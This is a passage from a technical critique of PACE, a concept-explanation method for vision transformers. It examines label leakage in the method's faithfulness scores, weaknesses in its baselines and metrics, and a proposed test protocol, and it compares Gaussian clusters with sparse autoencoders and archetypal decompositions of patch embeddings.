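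Jethani and colleagues count SHAP, LIME and common gradient methods among those that depend on the class, so the methods compared with PACE may have benefited too. Saliency can even reveal the label completely. If $w_n$ holds the classifier's coefficients for class $n$, the gradient of that class's score with respect to the final CLS vector is $w_n$, which is the same for every image with that predicted label. A regression on this gradient would score 1.00. Saliency scored about half that on the photographs, so the researchers must have taken the gradient with respect to something else or processed it further, but some trace of the label may remain.

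In PACE, the label leaks into a patch's concept assignment through the gradient of the label term, which the update divides by $J=197$. If all coefficients lie between −1 and 1, each entry of that gradient lies between −2 and 2, so the label can shift the log-odds between two concepts by at most 4/197, or about 0.02. For a patch split evenly between two concepts, this would move the probability of one of them from 0.500 to 0.505. But the limit on the coefficients appears only in the proof of the mutual information theorem, not in the method. With coefficients between −50 and 50, the shift could reach 1.0, which would move the same probability to 0.73.

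Even 0.02 isn't always negligible. In the earlier example of two concepts that differ only in their variances, the formula derived from PACE's objective separated them by 0.009 nats. In an implementation that uses this formula, the label could influence the assignment more than the patch does. The label also pushes all patches of an image in the same direction, and a logistic regression can amplify small but consistent differences with large coefficients. The limit on the label's effect on one patch therefore doesn't limit its effect on the faithfulness score.

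The decisive check is to infer $\theta_m$ without the label for both training and test images, then refit the regression and score it again. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the original score depends on seeing the label. A second check is to give PACE a false label for each test image. If the regression then predicts the false label, the explanation mostly reflects the label PACE was given. Wang and colleagues report neither check, though both take little computation because the learned concepts stay the same.

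*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025), a more recent method, is scored without this input. It runs k-means on the activations of several layers and describes an image by the sequence of clusters it passes through. It then trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the network's output from the cluster numbers alone. On photographs of celebrities with five hair types, the forest recovered 78 per cent of the network's predictions without the final layer's clusters, and about 90 per cent with 15 clusters from that layer. The lower figure is more informative, since clusters that close to the output may nearly restate the label. Neither figure is comparable with PACE's scores, because five classes are much easier to recover than 200.

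Even when the label is withheld, concepts could score highly because they describe the images well, whether or not they reflect the model. Suppose a bird classifier is right about 85 per cent of its test images. An ornithologist who identifies every bird correctly would match 85 per cent of its predictions without knowing anything about the classifier. The images that the model gets wrong distinguish these possibilities. If the regression on $\theta_m$ recovers the model's wrong label on those images, the concepts reflect something about the model. If it recovers the true species instead, they may only reflect the picture.

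### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

CRAFT's faithfulness on the photographs is about what random guessing would give. This is suspicious, because even crude information about an image should give a better score. The average colour of a flower photograph, for example, narrows down the species.

CRAFT's scores are probably near zero because it is trained separately for each class. Concept 7 for one species is then unrelated to concept 7 for another, so the values have no consistent meaning in a single regression across all species. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted CRAFT to produce one vector for the whole dataset. The scores therefore show that these vectors can't be compared across classes. CRAFT may still explain a single class well, as it was designed to do.

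Kroeger and Bindschaedler tuned CRAFT more carefully in their own comparison. They tried several numbers of concepts and patch sizes, ran each setting with two random seeds, and chose the setting that did best on the stability, redundancy and concentration of the concepts. For blond hair, both methods then found similar factors, such as warm colours and dark backgrounds. The comparison is only qualitative and uses a small convolutional network, but it suggests that CRAFT produces sensible concepts when tuned.

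The researchers also applied the attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to the 768 coordinates of an embedding, whereas people normally use them to highlight parts of an input. Both methods fit each image separately and involve random sampling. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 runs of SHAP but, to save time, only 10 of LIME. Averaging the scores doesn't reduce the noise in each explanation, whereas averaging the explanations themselves would.

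The evaluation lacks the most useful baseline, which would group the same patches with k-means and use the counts in each of 100 clusters as a vector in place of $\theta_m$. This baseline needs no covariances, Dirichlet distribution or label. PACE would have to outperform it to show that its extra components improve the explanation.

### What the stability and sparsity scores miss

An explainer that returns the same $\theta_m$ for every image gets a perfect stability score, so the score is useful only if explanations differ between images. Computing the same ratio for pairs of different images would show whether they do. If the ratio is 0.05 for an image and its copy, the method is stable if the ratio for two unrelated images is 1.2, but nearly constant if it is 0.06.

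PACE scored 0.05 on both Cars and CUB, which is surprisingly low. For an image with two concepts, bird and background, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, a ratio of 0.05 allows the bird's share to change by less than 0.03. A random crop could easily change it by more. Weighting by attention may keep the shares stable, since the CLS token may attend to the bird regardless of how much background the crop includes. But nearly constant explanations would also produce a low ratio, and a regression could still predict the label from small differences between them. Comparing the explanations of unrelated images would distinguish between these two causes.

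In one description of the method, Wang and colleagues list the altered copy's embeddings among the inputs for inferring $\theta_m$. If their implementation used the copy during testing, the stability score is circular in the same way as the faithfulness score. Switching off the corresponding term and explaining each image separately would again check for this.

The ratio also rises when a vector's length changes. A gradient that doubles in length without changing direction gets a ratio of 1.0, but PACE's vectors can't double in this way because they always sum to 1. The researchers mention rescaling the vectors before computing sparsity, but not before computing stability. Changes in length may therefore explain part of the other methods' poor scores, and comparing the vectors' directions as well would show how much.

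Stability may also not always be desirable in an explanation. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler added noise to images, they reported the change in cluster paths alongside the model's accuracy. With mild noise, at least 97 per cent of cluster assignments stayed the same and accuracy was at least 99 per cent. With more noise, the figures fell to 90 and 93 per cent. Rotating, shifting and rescaling the images left about 78 per cent of assignments unchanged, although accuracy was still above 90 per cent. They interpret this as an early warning that the network's internal processing has changed, which a more stable explainer would not have given.

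Sparsity has a different weakness. PACE's score of 0.48 on Flower means that 52 of the 100 concepts in an average image have shares above 0.001. That is less than a quarter of what one patch contributes on average, so many of these concepts may be irrelevant to a reader. Two invented images show how little the score reveals. In one, two concepts have shares of 0.45 and another 50 have shares of 0.002. In the other, 52 concepts have equal shares. Both score 0.48, but a person could summarise the first in a few words and would struggle with the second. The effective number of concepts,

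$$\frac{1}{\sum_k\theta_{mk}^2},$$

is 2.5 for the first image and 52 for the second. It also doesn't change when someone adds unused concepts.

The other two criteria hardly test anything. The definition of multi-level structure requires concept centres and covariances, so a method that represents concepts in another way can't get "Full", however useful its explanations are. Parsimony is just a setting for PACE and CRAFT, while the attribution methods get 768 because the embeddings have that many dimensions. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which discovers concepts described in words, has a better way to compare concept sets. It keeps the rest of the classifier the same, limits how many concepts the classifier can effectively use, and changes only the list of concepts. For PACE, one could similarly plot faithfulness when the regression receives only the 3, 5 or 10 largest shares of each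 image.

### Showing more than the centre of a concept

Besides the scores, Wang and colleagues show the top three concepts for each of three bird species and two cars, illustrating each concept with the five patches closest to its centre. The crested auklet's concepts are orange beak, grey feather, and rocks and moss; the rusty blackbird's are rusty feather, tail, and grass and branches; and the albatross's include ocean background and brown feather. Each bird's list includes one habitat, which is plausible because photographers usually find a species in the same surroundings.

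These pictures are encouraging, but the patches nearest a centre show little of the concept's spread. Suppose a petal concept has a standard deviation of 3 in shade and 1 in texture. A patch within 0.5 of the centre can differ from it in shade by at most a sixth of a standard deviation, so all the petals shown will have nearly the same shade, even if the concept ranges from white to dark purple. Picking the nearest patches removes most of the variation in the directions where the covariance is largest.

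A fuller display would have four rows of patches for each concept, with no more than one patch from any photograph:

- patches drawn at random, with probability proportional to their weight in the concept;
- patches at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations along the direction in which the concept varies most (the first eigenvector of $\Sigma_k$);
- patches that belong to the concept with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, next to examples of the rival concept;
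- patches that PACE assigns to the concept although their Mahalanobis distance is large.

Random examples can reveal mistakes that the most typical ones don't. Kroeger and Bindschaedler displayed up to 40 images for each path. One path for blond hair contained several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified, most of them in front of warm, earth-coloured backgrounds. This suggests that the background influenced the prediction.

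A single patch of 16 by 16 pixels is hard to recognise, so each one should appear next to its whole photograph. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied features from every layer of several vision transformers and found that people understood a feature much better when they saw the most active patch and the class as well as the image. However, a test of a concept's name should hide the class, because it can suggest the answer.

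### Naming concepts and testing the names

The names in the PACE paper are descriptions by its authors, who knew which species they were looking at. A name such as "long wing" is a hypothesis about which patches belong to the concept. A good name should fit the concept but not its closest neighbour, so it helps to compare the two. Kroeger and Bindschaedler made this kind of comparison for ViT-Base by showing a language model groups of images whose paths differed in a single layer and asking for short labels. The labels included contrasts such as "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones", but some were broad or overlapped.

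Researchers often test the name given to a neuron (a single unit of a network) by showing people the inputs that activate it most and asking whether the name fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this doesn't show whether the name fits inputs that activate the neuron less, or whether everything that fits the name activates the neuron. They instead use the correlation, over all inputs, between the neuron's activation and people's judgements of whether the name fits.

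For PACE, $\phi_{mjk}$ can replace the activation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patches belong to a concept and all 20 show purple petals, but 100 of the 1,000 patches show petals of various colours. The name "petal" fits every patch in the concept, so it passes the usual test, but its correlation with the concept is only 0.43 because it also fits 80 patches outside the concept. If 22 of the 1,000 patches show purple petals, the name "purple petal" has a correlation of 0.95.

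Measuring this for a rare concept takes many human judgements, because a small random sample may contain no purple petals. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images fit the name. They show people more of the images that will affect the correlation most, then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each image by the inverse of its chance of selection. This reduced the number of judgements needed by a factor of about 30.

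Errors by the raters are the other difficulty. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about 13 per cent of answers were wrong. Among 1,000 patches with 20 purple petals, one rater with that error rate would correctly say yes to about 17 and wrongly to about 127. The researchers combine several answers with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds that the name fits}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\Big(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\Big)^{\text{yes}-\text{no}},$$

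where $\beta$ is the proportion of images that fit before anyone has looked, and $\eta$ is the error rate (not a label coefficient here). With $\beta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.13$, three yes answers give a probability of 0.75. Two yes answers and one no give just 0.06, although a majority vote would accept the name. Combining answers in this way reduced the number of ratings by another factor of about five. Together, the two improvements cut the estimated cost of their study from 108,000 dollars to 720, or about 4 dollars per explanation. At that price, testing the names of 100 concepts would cost around 400 dollars.

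One can also test an explanation by starting from the concept's name. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) compares a neuron's activations on images that fit its proposed label with its activations on other images. To test "orange beak", one would collect new photographs of orange beaks on other species and of beaks in other colours, and see which patches PACE assigns to the concept.

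A study with people also needs a control, because people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters saw a random mix of learned features and raw neurons, without knowing which was which, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether each was interpretable. Sixteen participants from outside the field did the same, and both groups rated the learned features higher in every layer. For PACE, suitable controls would be k-means clusters and random groups of patches from the same photographs. High ratings would show that people understand the concepts, but not that the model uses them.

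A final human test evaluates the explanation as a whole. *S²COPE* (2026) judges a set of concepts by how well it describes an image and distinguishes that image from others. Someone could read the names and shares that PACE gives for one bird photograph and try to pick out that photograph from ten photographs of similar birds. If they can't, the explanation is too general to account for that image.

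### Tests with a known answer

In the most convincing test, the researchers already know what the model relies on. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, and gave 90 per cent of the cat pictures a red square and 90 per cent of the dog pictures a blue one. The network's accuracy was 96.5 per cent with these squares and 54 per cent with randomly coloured ones, so it had learned to rely on the colours. The most common cluster path contained 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue square. The path also included 52 cat pictures, so the grouping followed the square rather than the animal.

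PACE's synthetic dataset is a weaker test because the colours define the two classes, and a model has nothing else to learn. Saliency and AGI also score 1.00 on it. A better version would add coloured squares to the bird photographs and train ViT-Base on the altered images. PACE should find a concept for the squares, and a good ranking should put it near the top. A second model would be trained on photographs where the squares appear equally often in every class. PACE describes what images contain, so it may still find the concept, but the ranking should put the concept near the bottom.

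Existing annotations provide another check. CUB marks the positions of each bird's parts, including the beak, so one can measure how often patches assigned to "orange beak" lie on a beak. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) matches each annotated concept with the learned concept that fits it best and reports an F1 score, which combines the proportion of assigned examples that are correct with the proportion of correct examples found. With 100 concepts to choose from, some will match well by luck, so the matching and the scoring should use different images. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, because the vision transformer may divide birds up differently from the people who labelled them.

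### A test protocol

The order below puts cheap tests first, so that a user finds broken concepts before paying anyone to name them.

1. Divide the photographs into three sets: one for learning the concepts, one for choosing $K$ and the other settings, and one for the final scores. Keep all patches of a photograph in the same set.
2. Run the code on synthetic images with known concepts, using a $K$ close to the true number. Go on only if it finds them.
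3. Learn the concepts on the real data from five different starting values. Merge duplicates and mark the concepts that recur in at least four runs.
4. Infer $\theta_m$ for every image without the label or the altered copy. Measure faithfulness on the final set, and separately on the images that the model gets wrong.
5. Repeat step 4 with the true predicted label and then with a false one, to measure the leak.
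6. Compute the same scores for k-means counts with equal $K$, and for any rival method after tuning it on the second set.
7. Measure stability on altered copies that keep their predicted label, and divide it by the average difference between unrelated images. Report separately how often the predicted label changed.
8. Report the effective number of concepts per image, and faithfulness with only the largest 3, 5 and 10 shares.
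9. Train a second model with a planted cue and check that its concept ranks near the top.
10. Remove the leading concepts from the original model's embeddings and compare the fall in the class score with a random change of the same size.
11. For the concepts that pass, display patches from across the whole spread. Have one group of people propose names, without seeing the class labels.
12. Have a second group judge the names on new patches, with control clusters mixed in. Publish the correlation for every concept, and label those with low correlations "unnamed".

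## Choosing between Gaussian clusters and other decompositions

A Gaussian mixture assumes that each patch embedding comes from a single concept and that the embeddings of each concept form a single ellipsoid. PACE makes the same assumptions, so an image can contain many concepts but each patch has only one. Most competing methods treat an embedding as a sum of several concepts. A few keep one concept per patch but allow shapes other than an ellipsoid.

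### One concept per patch, or several at once

A patch assignment gives the probability that the patch belongs to each concept, not the proportion of each concept in the patch. If $\phi$ gives 0.5 to petal and 0.5 to leaf, the model treats the patch as entirely petal or entirely leaf, with equal probability.

Suppose the petal concept is centred at (10, 0) and the leaf concept at (0, 10), both with variance 1 in every direction. A patch on the edge of a petal might have the embedding (5, 5). It is about 7 standard deviations from both centres, so it fits neither concept, yet its assignment is (0.5, 0.5). An additive code describes the patch exactly, as half the petal vector plus half the leaf vector.

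The difference matters more for properties that can occur in the same patch, such as striped and yellow. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to an embedding and yellow adds (0, 1), with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Plain patches lie around (0, 0), striped ones around (1, 0), yellow ones around (0, 1), and patches that are both around (1, 1). A mixture with clusters only for plain, striped and yellow fits the last group badly, because that group is 10 standard deviations from the nearest centres. The mixture needs a fourth cluster, and nothing in the model connects that cluster to the striped or yellow one. An additive code can represent all four groups using one direction for stripes and one for yellow.

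If a patch can have or lack each of $n$ independent properties, a mixture needs $2^n$ clusters, one for each combination, while an additive code needs $n$ directions. Seven properties require 128 clusters, more than the 100 in PACE. Ten properties require 1,024 clusters, which have about 303 million parameters with full covariances, compared with 7,680 parameters for ten directions.

A mixture can use fewer clusters by stretching them. One cluster for all striped patches would have its centre at (1, 0.5) and a variance of 0.26 in the yellow direction. But if patches are either yellow or not, the density is highest at the centre, where there are no patches, and a reader can no longer tell the colour from the assignment. Stretching works much better for a property that varies continuously, such as shade.

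The count of $2^n$ is also a worst case. Properties that exclude each other, such as the beaks of different species, need one cluster each, just as they need one direction each. Real images are somewhere in between. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered ViT-Base's activations at four depths, with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which allows 800,000 combinations. Only 28,712 occurred on ImageNet, but the 100 most common covered just 17 per cent of the images, and the 1,000 most common 47 per cent. These combinations describe whole images, so they don't show how many clusters patches need, but they suggest that a hundred prototypes would leave out a lot.

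A user can test for additivity by editing one patch into four versions (plain, striped, yellow, and both striped and yellow) and comparing how the embedding changes when yellow is added to the plain version and to the striped one. If the two changes, averaged over many images, nearly agree, colour has its own direction and an additive code is the better description. A Gaussian mixture does not predict this agreement.

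### A common formula for the alternatives

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) formulates many of these methods as one problem. Let $A$ hold one embedding per row, $D$ one vector per concept, and $Z$ the amount of each concept in each embedding. Each method chooses $Z$ and $D$ to minimise the squared error of $A\approx ZD$, under its own constraints.

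| Method | Constraint | Description of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $Z$ has a single 1 | One concept, always at full strength |
| Orthogonal directions, as in PCA | The rows of $D$ are perpendicular and have length 1 | Any amounts, including negative ones |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (CRAFT) | $Z\ge0$ and $D\ge0$ | A sum of parts that can't cancel |
| Archetypal analysis | Each row of $D$ is a weighted average of real embeddings | A blend of concepts that resemble real data |
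| Sparse autoencoder | An encoder computes $Z$, with few nonzero entries per row | A sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary |

A Gaussian mixture fits this scheme only partly. Its centres could be the rows of $D$, but the formula has no place for covariances. The treatment of strength also differs. Non-negative amounts of the concept vectors fill a cone, and doubling any vector in a cone gives another vector in it. In an additive code, (2, 0) is therefore "twice as striped" as (1, 0), while for the striped cluster above it is an outlier at 10 standard deviations. (Rocchi and colleagues state that the amounts are non-negative in all the methods they list, but perpendicular directions alone don't guarantee this.)

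Concepts in CRAFT's factorisation can't cancel each other out, so each one has to account for something that is present, and they often look like parts. Like Language-Anchored Decomposition, CRAFT suits transformer embeddings poorly because they contain negative numbers.

In the comparison that Wang and colleagues ran for PACE, CRAFT's concepts hardly predicted the labels of photographs. They did much better in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024), where Boubekki, Fadel and Mair learned 20 concepts for each bird species in CUB, merged them into one set, and trained a random forest to predict the species. With CRAFT's concepts, the forest was right 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for the ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) that supplied the activations. The network and the target differ from those in PACE's test, but the result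 supports the suspicion that CRAFT scored badly there because its vectors weren't comparable across classes. The forest used 4,000 concepts, so its accuracy shows that the concepts contain enough information to predict species about as well as the network, but doesn't show that they can do so in a short explanation.

### Clusters without Gaussians

Boubekki and colleagues' own method, NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations), runs k-means on features from several depths at once. For each position in the image, it takes the vector from each chosen block, divides it by its length and joins the scaled vectors into one. Earlier blocks contribute fine detail and later ones more abstract content. The next table compares NAVE with CRAFT on ResNet-50. Localisation is the percentage of images in which the largest box that fits inside a concept's region overlaps an object's labelled box by more than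 half.

| Method | Species accuracy (CUB) | Localisation (VOC07) | Localisation (VOC12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 57.2 | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| NAVE, last block | 61.6 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| NAVE, last two blocks | 66.0 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| NAVE, last three blocks | 54.6 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

Adding a second block helps, but adding a third hurts. Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge that the localisation scores are optimistic because the test uses the labelled box to choose the best region. NAVE also had 5 clusters per image while CRAFT had 10, so CRAFT's regions are smaller and less able to cover a whole object.

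For vision transformers, Boubekki and colleagues recommend using only the last block, so the main idea of the method doesn't carry over. Their results also suggest that clustering may work poorly on ViT-Base. It scored 44.1 on VOC07, slightly below an untrained small transformer at 45.2, while a small transformer trained on ImageNet scored 68.7. They suspect that the larger model splits objects into pieces that are too small or adds spurious concepts. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a Base-sized DINOv2 scored 63.8. Training without labels may preserve regions that training for classification doesn't, but that wouldn't explain the small classifier's high score.

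NAVE's comparison of DINOv2 with and without registers is more reassuring. K-means grouped the artefacts described by Darcet and colleagues either with a background concept or in their own cluster, and objects stayed intact. But NAVE divides every vector by its length before clustering, so this doesn't show that artefacts would leave objects intact when the vectors aren't normalised.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler's Cluster Paths clusters each depth separately, so its 160 clusters on ViT-Base can form 800,000 combinations. K-means on vectors joined across depths would need a separate cluster for each combination.

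*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about cluster shape. It defines a concept as a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface in the embedding space. The method first compresses the 768 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then runs HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparse ones and labels the points in between as noise. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance, and unusual patches can be left unassigned.

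The researchers compared Gaussian clusters with k-means, PCA and multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) on four Base-sized transformers. MCD represents a concept as a flat subspace. It tries to write each embedding as a combination of a few others, and groups embeddings that can be written in terms of each other into the same subspace. The comparison assumes that a layer's concepts should agree best with those of an adjacent layer, and each score is the fraction of layers where they do. These are the results for patches.

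| Concept | Trained with labels | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction (PCA) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Subspace (MCD) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Sphere (k-means) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Manifold (UMAP and HDBSCAN) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For patches, k-means ties with the manifold method on two models and loses narrowly on the other two. With about eleven layers per model, the difference between 0.81 and 0.90 is a single layer, so this is weak evidence that curved shapes matter. The manifold method's lead is larger for CLS vectors. Agreement between layers also doesn't show that an explanation is good. HDBSCAN classified many points as noise, and Vielhaben and colleagues couldn't use enough samples to tell real noise from rare concepts.

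Their findings on the model trained with labels are more relevant to PACE, which Wang and colleagues tested on the same kind of model. Between the ninth and tenth layers, its patch clusters suddenly align much better with the image's class. A cluster from a late layer may therefore group patches by the kind of image they come from as well as by what they show. UMAP also distorted this model's late layers more than those of the other models, so the clusters there are less reliable.

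### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder computes an amount for every concept in its dictionary, keeps the largest few and adds up their vectors:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(We+b),\qquad \hat e=\sum_k z_k d_k .$$

A sparse autoencoder learns the encoder ($W$ and $b$) and the concept vectors $d_k$ together by making the reconstruction $\hat e$ as close as possible to the embedding $e$. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one on the Base-sized DINOv2 with 32,000 concepts, 8 of them active per token, and it accounts for more than 88 per cent of the variance. A patch can have both "striped" and "yellow" among its eight active concepts.

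An additive code also makes it easier to link concepts to a prediction when a linear classifier reads the embeddings. If $w$ holds the classifier's coefficients for a class and $r$ is the error $e-\hat e$, then

$$w^Te=\sum_k z_k\,w^Td_k+w^Tr,$$

so each concept makes a definite contribution to the score. A patch in Gaussian cluster $k$ gives $w^T\mu_k+w^T(e-\mu_k)$ instead. If the centre contributes 2 and the deviation contributes −1.5, something that the explanation doesn't name has cancelled three quarters of the concept's effect.

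Using these contributions, Fel and colleagues found a type of concept that a reader of cluster explanations could easily misinterpret. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active everywhere except on the animal. When the researchers removed the animal, the concept disappeared from the background, so it apparently encodes that the object is somewhere else in the image. PACE could assign the same patches to a cluster and display only grass or sky, which a reader could mistake for a background concept. The albatross's "ocean background" might be such a concept, although DINOv2, the model Fel and colleagues studied, is different from the one PACE explained. Removing the bird and checking whether the ocean patches change cluster would test this.

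*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) uses PatchSAE to apply sparse autoencoders to patches in CLIP and in MaPLe, a version of CLIP adapted to new tasks. Both versions share one dictionary, so researchers can compare which concepts each uses. A residual replacement model, proposed in 2025, replaces the transformer's own computations with sparse features from every layer. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input through sparse features, so researchers can trace how features in one layer produce features in another, which they can't do with clusters of patches in a single layer.

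The main weakness of sparse autoencoders is that they are unstable. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) tested five dictionary-learning methods on four vision models and found that small changes in the training data led to quite different dictionaries for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The traditional methods were more stable but reconstructed the embeddings less well. The archetypal variant reduces the instability by requiring every concept vector to be a weighted average of real embeddings. Fel and colleagues used it for DINOv2 and approximated the range of real embeddings with 128,000 k-means centres, so their additive code is partly built on clusters.

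The learned concepts may also not match human ones. Rocchi and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, which learn from labelled concepts. For a vision transformer on CUB, the autoencoder's activations explained 81 per cent of the variance in the labelled concepts' activations, while those of an untrained autoencoder with random weights explained 71 per cent. On a stricter test, which matches individual concepts and checks whether the same ones are most active in each image, the trained autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.13 and the random one 0.07. A large dictionary can therefore contain the right information even if few of its concepts correspond to a human label. Anyone who scores PACE's concepts against labels should also include a random control.

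### Concepts with several dimensions

A standard sparse autoencoder gives each concept one direction, so a concept can vary only in strength. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes a method that gives each concept a block of directions. The encoder computes a short vector for each block, keeps the blocks whose vectors have the largest norms, and sets the others to zero. An embedding is then a sum of a few concepts, each with a position in its own subspace. One block learned from DINOv3, a newer DINO model, represents arches, and different positions in it correspond to the base, side and top of the arch.

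This keeps the additive view and, like a Gaussian cluster's covariance, also describes variation within a concept. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) roughly measures how many dimensions a visual concept has using the stable rank, which is the total variance across all directions divided by the variance in the largest one. If a concept has variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 around zero, its stable rank is 8/4 = 2. For DINOv3, the average stable rank was between two and four, even though each block had 16 dimensions available. However, stable rank gives little weight to directions with small variance. A concept with one variance of 1 and fifteen of 0.1 has a stable rank of 2.5, although it varies in all 16 dimensions.

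A Gaussian cluster needs more than three directions, because its covariance has to describe everything that differs between its patches. A block describes only one concept's contribution, after the other blocks have accounted for theirs. Suppose each patch contains eight concepts that vary independently and with equal variance, and a cluster gathers the patches that share one of them. Seven eighths of the variance in that cluster then comes from the other concepts. The ellipsoid for "arch" would mostly describe stone, light, position and whatever else appears with arches. This is perhaps the most serious consequence of the additive view for PACE, since the covariances are its main advantage over k-means.

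Gaussians are also awkward for concepts whose embeddings form a curved shape. Fel, Kowal and Byun revisited an older convolutional network, InceptionV1, in which separate neurons respond to curves at different angles. A block recovered all the angles as one continuous structure. As a simplified example, suppose the embeddings of curves at all angles are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. A single Gaussian has its centre in the middle of the circle, where there are no embeddings, and a variance of 0.5 in each direction. Every embedding then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2, so the choice of patches "closest to the centre" is arbitrary. A mixture can cover the circle with several clusters, each for a range of angles, but a reader would see them as unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders split the circle in much the same way.

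### What is known about the shape of the embedding space

The concept cones of Rocchi and colleagues provide a way to compare methods, but they don't measure how embeddings are distributed. Fel and colleagues' work on DINOv2 provides the most direct evidence on patch embeddings, but it doesn't settle how they are distributed.

One proposal is that embeddings form a Minkowski sum of convex regions, meaning the set of all vectors made by adding one point from each region. Each region consists of all weighted averages of a few extreme points, called archetypes. A patch on a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals with a point near "brown" in a region for colours. Three regions with four archetypes each need only 12 archetypes to allow 64 combinations of extremes, so combinations such as striped and yellow don't each need a separate cluster.

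Part of the argument comes from the transformer's design. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs, so the possible outputs of attention form a Minkowski sum of regions, one per head. The argument has two gaps. The value vectors come from the image's own tokens, so the regions differ from image to image, while the hypothesis needs archetypes that many images share. The rest of the layer also adds the old vector and the output of a nonlinear network, which may not preserve the shape of the sum.

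Three experiments provide what Fel and colleagues call preliminary evidence.

- On a straight line between two patch embeddings, the points in the middle quickly move away from all real embeddings. Paths made of short steps between neighbouring patches stay close to them.
- With 10 archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructs the embeddings at least as well as the sparse autoencoder.
- Archetypes tend to be active in groups, as they would if they belonged to separate regions.

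The first result rules out one big ellipsoid filled with embeddings, but not a mixture of many, because a line between two clusters also crosses empty space. The result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that embeddings form a Minkowski sum of convex regions. Such a sum is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits only if different patches use different regions, or if the embeddings leave much of the sum empty. One could test the ellipsoids by drawing lines between embeddings of patches in the same cluster. If the midpoints are far from the embedding of any real patch, the cluster is curved or hollow and a Gaussian describes it poorly.

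The second comparison isn't quite fair either, because the archetypes are fitted separately to the 256 patches of each image, whereas the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. The result does show that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions, which Fel and colleagues also found with PCA. But clusters that describe single images well may not be shared across the dataset.

If the archetypal picture is right, the purest examples of a concept are at the edge of a region, not in the middle. If embeddings evenly fill an equilateral triangle whose corners are three archetypes, a Gaussian fitted to them has its centre where the archetypes blend equally. The squared Mahalanobis distance from that centre averages 2 but is 8 at each corner, further out than 98 per cent of points drawn from a true Gaussian. Displaying the patches closest to the centre would therefore show mixtures,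 and an outlier check would flag the clearest examples. If most embeddings gather near the corners instead, three Gaussians would describe them well.

Even a correct hypothesis of this kind would not identify the concepts uniquely. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles, so we can't tell from its shape which set of concepts produced it. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers can't recover the concepts from one layer's embeddings alone and will need information from earlier layers and from attention.

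All this evidence comes from models trained without labels. DINOv2's training compares embeddings with large sets of learned prototypes, which may encourage blends of archetypes. None of these studies measured how well ellipsoids fit the patch embeddings of a ViT-Base trained to classify, so the case against PACE's assumption is indirect. It would be more informative to fit a Gaussian mixture and a sparse autoencoder with equal numbers of parameters to the same patch embeddings, then compare them on held-out images.

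### The case for mixtures

The best argument for a mixture over an additive code is that its assignments are probabilities on a common scale. An autoencoder's amount of 3.7 can't be compared between concepts, because each concept has its own scale. Ideally the probabilities are also calibrated, so that of all patches assigned to a concept with probability 0.8, about 80 per cent belong to it. The theory implies this only if the clusters are Gaussian and the patches independent, and with 768 dimensions nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1. Calibration therefore needs to be checked with labelled patches.

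Outlier detection is a stronger reason to choose Gaussian clusters, because the mixture already provides the distances needed to flag unfamiliar patches. An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also flag them, but it misses strange combinations of familiar concepts, because the autoencoder can often reconstruct these perfectly.

Having few concepts also makes it practical to inspect them all. At one minute each, a person can look through 100 concepts in under two hours, while 32,000 would take more than 500 hours. Explaining one image requires only the active concepts, but an auditor who wants to know everything a model might be detecting has to review the whole dictionary. For an audit, a coarse description that someone has read in full may be more useful than a precise one that is too long to finish.

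Mixtures can also borrow from the additive view. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies mixtures of factor analysers to language models. These are Gaussian clusters with a low-rank covariance, and they describe an embedding in cluster $k$ as

$$e\approx\mu_k+W_kh,$$

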